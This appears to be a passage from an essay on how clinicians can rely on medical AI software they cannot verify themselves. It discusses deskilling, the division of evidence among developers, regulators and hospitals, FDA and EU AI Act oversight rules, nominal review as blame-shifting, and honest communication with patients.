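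Experienced doctors may need these measures less than trainees do. *AI as Teammate* (2026) calls deskilling the most visible loss, though that is true only where someone measures unaided performance. It also considers deskilling the most straightforward loss to repair in principle, by restoring the practice that AI displaced. But a trainee who never learned the skill has nothing to restore, and needs a teacher who still has it. In *AI made me a better doctor. It's made medicine students worse*, Bedard writes that she uses AI in her practice all the time but worries about what it does to her students. Banning AI during training could also do harm, since the three Polish endoscopists who trained with it later found more adenomas than the three who trained without it. Testing trainees without AI at regular intervals would show which of them need more unaided practice.

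Hospitals may provide too little of this practice, because doctors take their skills with them when they change jobs. In the model by Singh and colleagues, employers invest less in skill when workers can leave, unless workers care enough about developing skills to choose employers who help. If every specialist had to pass a test without AI to renew their certification, all hospitals would have the same reason to pay for practice.

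## Who should do the checking when the clinician cannot?

Even a radiologist who has kept all her skill cannot learn from her own patients how reliable a system is. Suppose she gets 100 CT flags a year and eventually finds out which were right. If 8 were right last year and only 4 are right this year, she can't conclude much, because chance alone would produce a result that low about one year in ten. A hospital that pooled 5,000 flags a year from all its doctors would see the same drop as a fall from 400 right flags to 200, and would know that something had changed.

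### Evidence in several hands

No one has all the evidence about a medical AI system, just as no single author had all the evidence in Hardwig's physics article.

| Who | What they can find out | What they usually cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which data trained the system, how it did in tests, what each update changed | Which patients and scanners it will meet in a particular hospital |
| Regulator | Whether the developer's tests support the developer's claims | How the system does after it is sold, unless someone reports problems |
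| Hospital | How often the system is right here | Why it goes wrong, without the developer's help |
| Clinician | Whether the input is sound and the patient unusual | The system's error rate |

If these four pass on what they know, the CT doctor can have good reason to rely on the software without having tested it. But the physicists worked on one project and could ask each other questions, whereas these four may never speak. The developer may know that nearly all the test scans came from one make of scanner, and the hospital's technicians may know that the hospital switched to another make in March. If neither fact reaches the doctor, she will be relying on a test that no longer applies, even if everyone did their own job carefully.

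Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, argue that clinicians need what they call an institutional explanation. It gives reasons for relying on a system in practice, such as what its designers wanted it to do, how they worked with its intended users, what they did about bias, and when its next audit is due. They compare this with how a doctor would defend her own reliability, by saying that she learned from pictures under a supervisor, is most comfortable with certain conditions on certain types of skin, and can make mistakes but is usually right.

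One example is Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease, which was about 90 per cent accurate on sharp, well-lit, centred photographs. In clinics, many photographs were dark or blurred. The software often could not read them and became a burden to the nurses. They might have foreseen this from a description of the training photographs, but not from an accuracy figure.

Theunissen and Browning also return to the pneumonia network that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. A list of the features behind the rating would have put asthma at the top, but the doctors were already puzzled by the link between asthma and low risk. Theunissen and Browning think engineers and clinicians would have to work together on site to discover that the predictions depended on patients receiving the usual care, since neither group knows enough alone.

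An institutional explanation also goes out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals used a model from Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had independently tested it. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible at first, when the alternatives were hearsay and unreviewed studies. But they think that eight months later, after the virus, the patients and the treatments had changed, hospitals should no longer have relied on the unchanged model without testing it.

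A weakness of this proposal is that the company selling the software would write much of the explanation. Durán and Jongsma objected that a program which explains another program needs checking too, and so does an institution that explains itself. The clinician has better reason to believe the explanation if someone with no stake in the sale could expose a false one, for instance by comparing the developer's figures with the hospital's own counts. Theunissen and Browning argue from examples, so researchers still need to test whether such explanations improve clinicians' decisions.

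### The doctor as stand-in

When this evidence does not reach the doctor, the patient must still decide whether to accept the software's answer. Buhr, Onder and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence in the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, call this situation a "reliability gap", in which neither doctor nor patient can independently verify that the system is reliable. The patient accepts the answer because he trusts the doctor, who becomes a proxy for reliability that she cannot confirm.

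Buhr and colleagues think this puts the doctor in a difficult position because trust and reliance involve different expectations. We trust a friend to return a borrowed car because he ought to, but we rely on the car to start because it started yesterday. The patient trusts the doctor to act in his interest, but even if she does so faultlessly, what happens to him also depends on whether the software works.

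Buhr and colleagues describe three cases, each harder for the doctor to check than the last. With software that detects melanoma, the doctor can look at the mole and confirm the finding. With software that predicts how a patient's Alzheimer's disease will progress, she can judge whether the prediction is plausible, but she has to wait to find out whether it was accurate. With a chatbot that provides psychotherapy, she can judge whether its replies make sense, but success with one patient is poor evidence about the next. If the chatbot fails, they expect the patient to see this as a failure of the doctor's competence and oversight.

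They are too optimistic about their first case, a doctor who uses the melanoma software on her own patients. They think she can detect bias and notice when the software needs an update. She can check its answers one at a time, but she has the same problem as the CT doctor with her 100 flags. If the software misses twice as many melanomas on dark skin as on light skin, and she sees three melanomas on dark skin in a year, she will probably never find out.

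Interviews support the idea that patients transfer their trust from people to software. In *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, participants at a hospital that used AI for diagnosis based their trust in the AI partly on earlier experiences with healthcare professionals. One man mentioned his hernia operation, knee replacement and shoulder treatment, and concluded that the staff were very skilful. Good treatment is some evidence that the hospital is well run, and a well-run hospital may choose and monitor its software carefully. But it is little evidence that the software can recognise prostate cancer, so his trust is reasonable only if somebody at the hospital does choose and monitor the software carefully.

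Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, would relieve the doctor of this role by restricting when she may use opaque systems. Chan allows their use only when the doctor can independently confirm the answer, as a writer confirms a spellchecker's suggestion, or when the patient's situation is so desperate that the possible benefits clearly outweigh the drawbacks. Otherwise, Chan argues, the doctor could not explain her decisions, and patients are owed explanations. This rule would stop a family doctor in a town without an eye specialist from using software to look for diabetic eye damage. But she could still explain what the disease is, why it threatens sight and what treatment involves, so most of her patients would probably be worse off under the rule.

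### American law and the basis for a recommendation

In the United States, who has to check the software depends largely on what kind of data it analyses. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out which programs the agency treats as medical devices. The FDA issued it on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from 6 January. It is guidance, so it explains how the agency reads the law but does not bind anyone. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software for professionals is exempt from device regulation if it meets four conditions:

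1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern such as an ECG trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published studies.
3. It supports a professional's decision or recommends something to her.
4. It is intended to let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

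The CT software fails the first condition because the guidance lists locating a suspected nodule as an example of image analysis. It remains a device whether or not the doctor can check its answers, so a regulator examines it before she uses it. That examination may be limited, since few authorised devices have been tested for their effect on patient outcomes, but it does not rely on the doctor to do the checking.

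A language model that works from the patient's notes may meet all four conditions. In that case the FDA does not have to examine it, because the doctor is supposed to be able to. The law therefore relies most on the clinician's check when no regulator has checked the model.

Whether she can perform it depends on what "the basis" means. According to Frier Levitt, a law firm, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state in plain language its intended use, intended patients, required inputs, and how its developers built and validated it. A doctor could use these facts to judge whether the system suits her patient, but not whether a particular recommendation is right. If she needs to know the correct dose of a blood thinner, reading how the developers validated the model is no substitute for reading the study the model cites.

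The guidance does account for some limits on what a clinician can review. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that estimates the risk of future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. But it would regulate the same program if the program also used genetic variants with no established relevance, or if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. A doctor would not know how to interpret the variants, and would have little time to think about a 24-hour prediction. The National Law Review reports that the agency will also consider time pressure and the level of automation when it decides whether a product allows independent review.

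Other parts of the guidance make review harder. The FDA will tolerate software that gives only one recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate. A doctor who consults the software because she doesn't know her options cannot tell whether others would be appropriate, and she has no second recommendation for comparison. The fourth condition concerns only what the software is intended to enable, so a company can meet it even if no doctor ever has time for the review.

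### European law and human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

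A clinician can do several of these things if someone gives her the right information. Any doctor can disregard a flag, and one who has read a clear description of the software can know its main limitations. Knowing when to disregard a flag is harder. The trial of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggests that awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard.

When an AI system identifies someone remotely by their face or other bodily features, the article generally requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for medicine. A similar rule would be feasible for CT scans, which a second radiologist can read, but not for the opioid score, because no one could confirm what the patient will do next year.

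These duties do not apply yet. In April 2026, Eren Akgün and Akgün expected the Act to become fully applicable between 2026 and 2027. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other European laws already cover, such as medical devices. Device law still applies in the meantime.

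### Does a nominal check only shift the blame?

If a hospital requires a doctor to approve answers she cannot judge, her signature may protect the hospital more than the patient. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because the person absorbs the blame for a system she barely controls, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

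The law may put the doctor at risk whatever she decides. *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* (Aiersilan, 2026) cites legal work in which doctors could be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for failing to use an accurate tool that was available. Aiersilan proposes treating doctor and AI as a single entity responsible for the diagnosis. But software cannot pay damages or lose a licence, so the doctor would still carry all of the responsibility unless the developer and the hospital took on part of it.

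Eren Akgün and Akgün call oversight that exists only on paper an "epistemic placebo". They define it as oversight that is documented and appears compliant but lacks at least one of a competent reviewer designated by the hospital, a specified review process, consequences for skipping the review, and a record that an auditor can inspect. They think it is worse than no safeguard in one respect, because an institution that believes it has dealt with oversight has less reason to pay for effective oversight.

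Their definition identifies many empty arrangements, but not all. Suppose a hospital appoints an experienced pain specialist to review every opioid score, gives her a written procedure, disciplines her if she skips a case and records each decision. All four elements are present, but she still can't tell which scores are wrong, so patients may be no safer. To find out whether a review protects anyone, a hospital has to measure how many errors the reviewer catches. For clinics with few resources, Eren Akgün and Akgün accept a log that records only whether someone reviewed each output, and such a log could be complete even if nobody had caught a mistake.

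The best reply to this critique is that a person who can refuse is useful even if she cannot verify the answer. The doctor can reject the result of a misfiled scan without knowing anything about nodules. If a patient says he would rather die than have more chemotherapy, she can set aside a recommendation for another round, however accurate the prediction behind it. She can also delay action, as when the CT doctor says that no one should operate on the spot until another test has been done, even though she doesn't know it is a vessel.

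The hospital can also learn from refusals. If 30 doctors reject flags beside blood vessels and record why, the hospital can see a pattern that none of them could see alone, and ask the developer to investigate. This matters especially after an update, because a fault in a new version can affect every hospital that installs it on the same day.

A right to refuse can also do harm, since doctors will reject some correct answers. Refusal therefore usually works better as a request for another check than as the final decision. It must also be a realistic option, but the specialist in Toro-Tobon's thyroid example risked a lawsuit by overriding the AI. Aiersilan suggests that hospitals protect clinicians who critically override a flawed recommendation. This protection would help little if it depended on the recommendation turning out to be flawed, because clinicians cannot know that when they decide.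 Hospitals should instead protect any refusal that was reasonable on the evidence the clinician had.

Eren Akgün and Akgün propose dividing responsibility among several parties, which is better than relying on a single signature. Developers would be responsible for validating the model and managing updates. Hospitals would be responsible for deciding what kind of check each output needs, making sure someone carries it out, and detecting harm. Clinicians would do the daily reviewing, and outside auditors would examine the records. Eren Akgün and Akgün acknowledge that this assumes cooperation, although vendors know more about their products than hospitals do and have commercial reasons not to share that knowledge. They recommend writing transparency into the purchase contract, which is probably when a hospital has most influence over a vendor.

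### Four questions about the man's scan

A clinician who cannot test a system can still find out whether others have. The CT doctor could ask whether anyone has tested the software on patients like this man, whether anyone is monitoring it in this hospital, what would show that the flag was wrong, and what harm a mistake would cause.

Suppose the developer's documents give a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 per cent in adults of his age, but no separate figures for small spots near blood vessels. The first answer is a partial yes. As in the earlier example, about 8 per cent of flags among patients like him are right. The department used to track its flags and their outcomes, but stopped when the new scanner arrived. The 8 per cent is still the best figure she has, though it may be too high.

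She can look for evidence against the flag straight away by checking whether the spot continues as a tube in the neighbouring images. If the images are too coarse to be sure, a colleague could read the scan without knowing about the flag, and a second scan in a few months would show whether the spot had grown.

The last question determines how much certainty she needs. Suppose her own readings are right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not there is cancer, and her mistakes are independent of the software's. Her impression that the spot is a vessel lowers the chance of cancer from about 8 to about 2 per cent. Among 1,000 such patients, 22 would have cancer and 978 would not. If a second scan would catch those cancers in time, scanning everyone again is worthwhile as long as missing a cancer is at least 44 times as bad as an unnecessary scan. If her reading adds nothing to the software's,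 the chance of cancer stays at 8 per cent, and missing one need only be 11 times as bad.

Most people would probably consider a missed lung cancer more than 44 times as bad as an extra scan, so she should order the scan. She should not order a biopsy yet, because a needle in the lung can make it collapse, and at least nine in ten of these patients would have taken that risk for nothing. Eren Akgün and Akgün include reversibility among their conditions for trusting an AI's output, and reversibility is a good reason to prefer the scan here. If the flag was wrong, the man has lost a morning and received some radiation, whereas surgery to remove part of his lung would be permanent.

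Asking the same questions can show that a system should have little influence. If a doctor withholds an opioid because of a high risk score, nothing that happens afterwards could reveal whether the patient would have used it safely. A mistake would leave him in untreated pain. Unless someone has tested the score well on similar patients, the doctor should not base the decision on it alone.

Theunissen and Browning give a real example in which staff could answer almost none of these questions. A friend of one of them had finished a gruelling course of chemotherapy, and her cancer was gone. Staff told her that a machine-learning system predicted a much lower risk of recurrence if she had another round. She found them very pushy, but they could not tell her how the system's developers had trained it, which cancers it predicted best, what it had based her prediction on, or when it had last been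 evaluated. This is one patient's account, but it shows what can happen when clinicians pass on a system's prediction without having the evidence for it.

### What she can tell the patient

Doctors may be tempted not to tell patients that they use AI. Buhr and colleagues cite an online experiment in which people trusted a doctor working alone more than one working with AI. They also cite research in which patients wanted to know who oversees such tools, how doctors use them and how the tools affect their care. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* argues that the duty to inform patients was built for a relationship between two people and relied on a single source of authority, which AI undermines.

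*The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* lists the conditions that must hold for a patient to be justified in trusting that his doctor is aiming for the best outcome and involving him. The doctor has to understand how his condition relates to the possible treatments, trust the source of her evidence, understand the benefits and harms, and convey them clearly. She can do this without being able to explain a neural network, but she needs some reason to trust the software. A doctor who does not know whether anyone has tested it should therefore not present its answer as established.

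The CT doctor can tell the man that she thinks the spot is a blood vessel but is not certain, that the hospital's software marked it as suspicious, and that most such marks turn out not to be cancer. She can recommend another scan, explaining that it carries little risk and would show whether the spot is growing. If he asks why the software marked it, she can truthfully say she doesn't know. Chan quotes researchers who found that patients trust a physician who admits not knowing and promises to find out more than one who dismisses the question.

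A family doctor who cannot interpret retinal photographs can say so, and then tell the patient how well the software did in tests and which result would lead her to refer him to a specialist. She should not claim to have checked an answer that she has only read. If software flags a possible cancer, a doctor should not tell the patient only that the software is 90 per cent accurate, because he would probably take this to mean a 90 per cent chance of cancer.

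Patients may also ask who is responsible if the software is wrong. *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* reports that accountability for errors was one of the uncertainties patients and physicians had to negotiate. The doctor can answer for her own decision to order a second scan, and she can tell the man whom to contact at the hospital about the software. Agreeing to the plan does not make him responsible, since he is even less able than she is to find out whether the software works.
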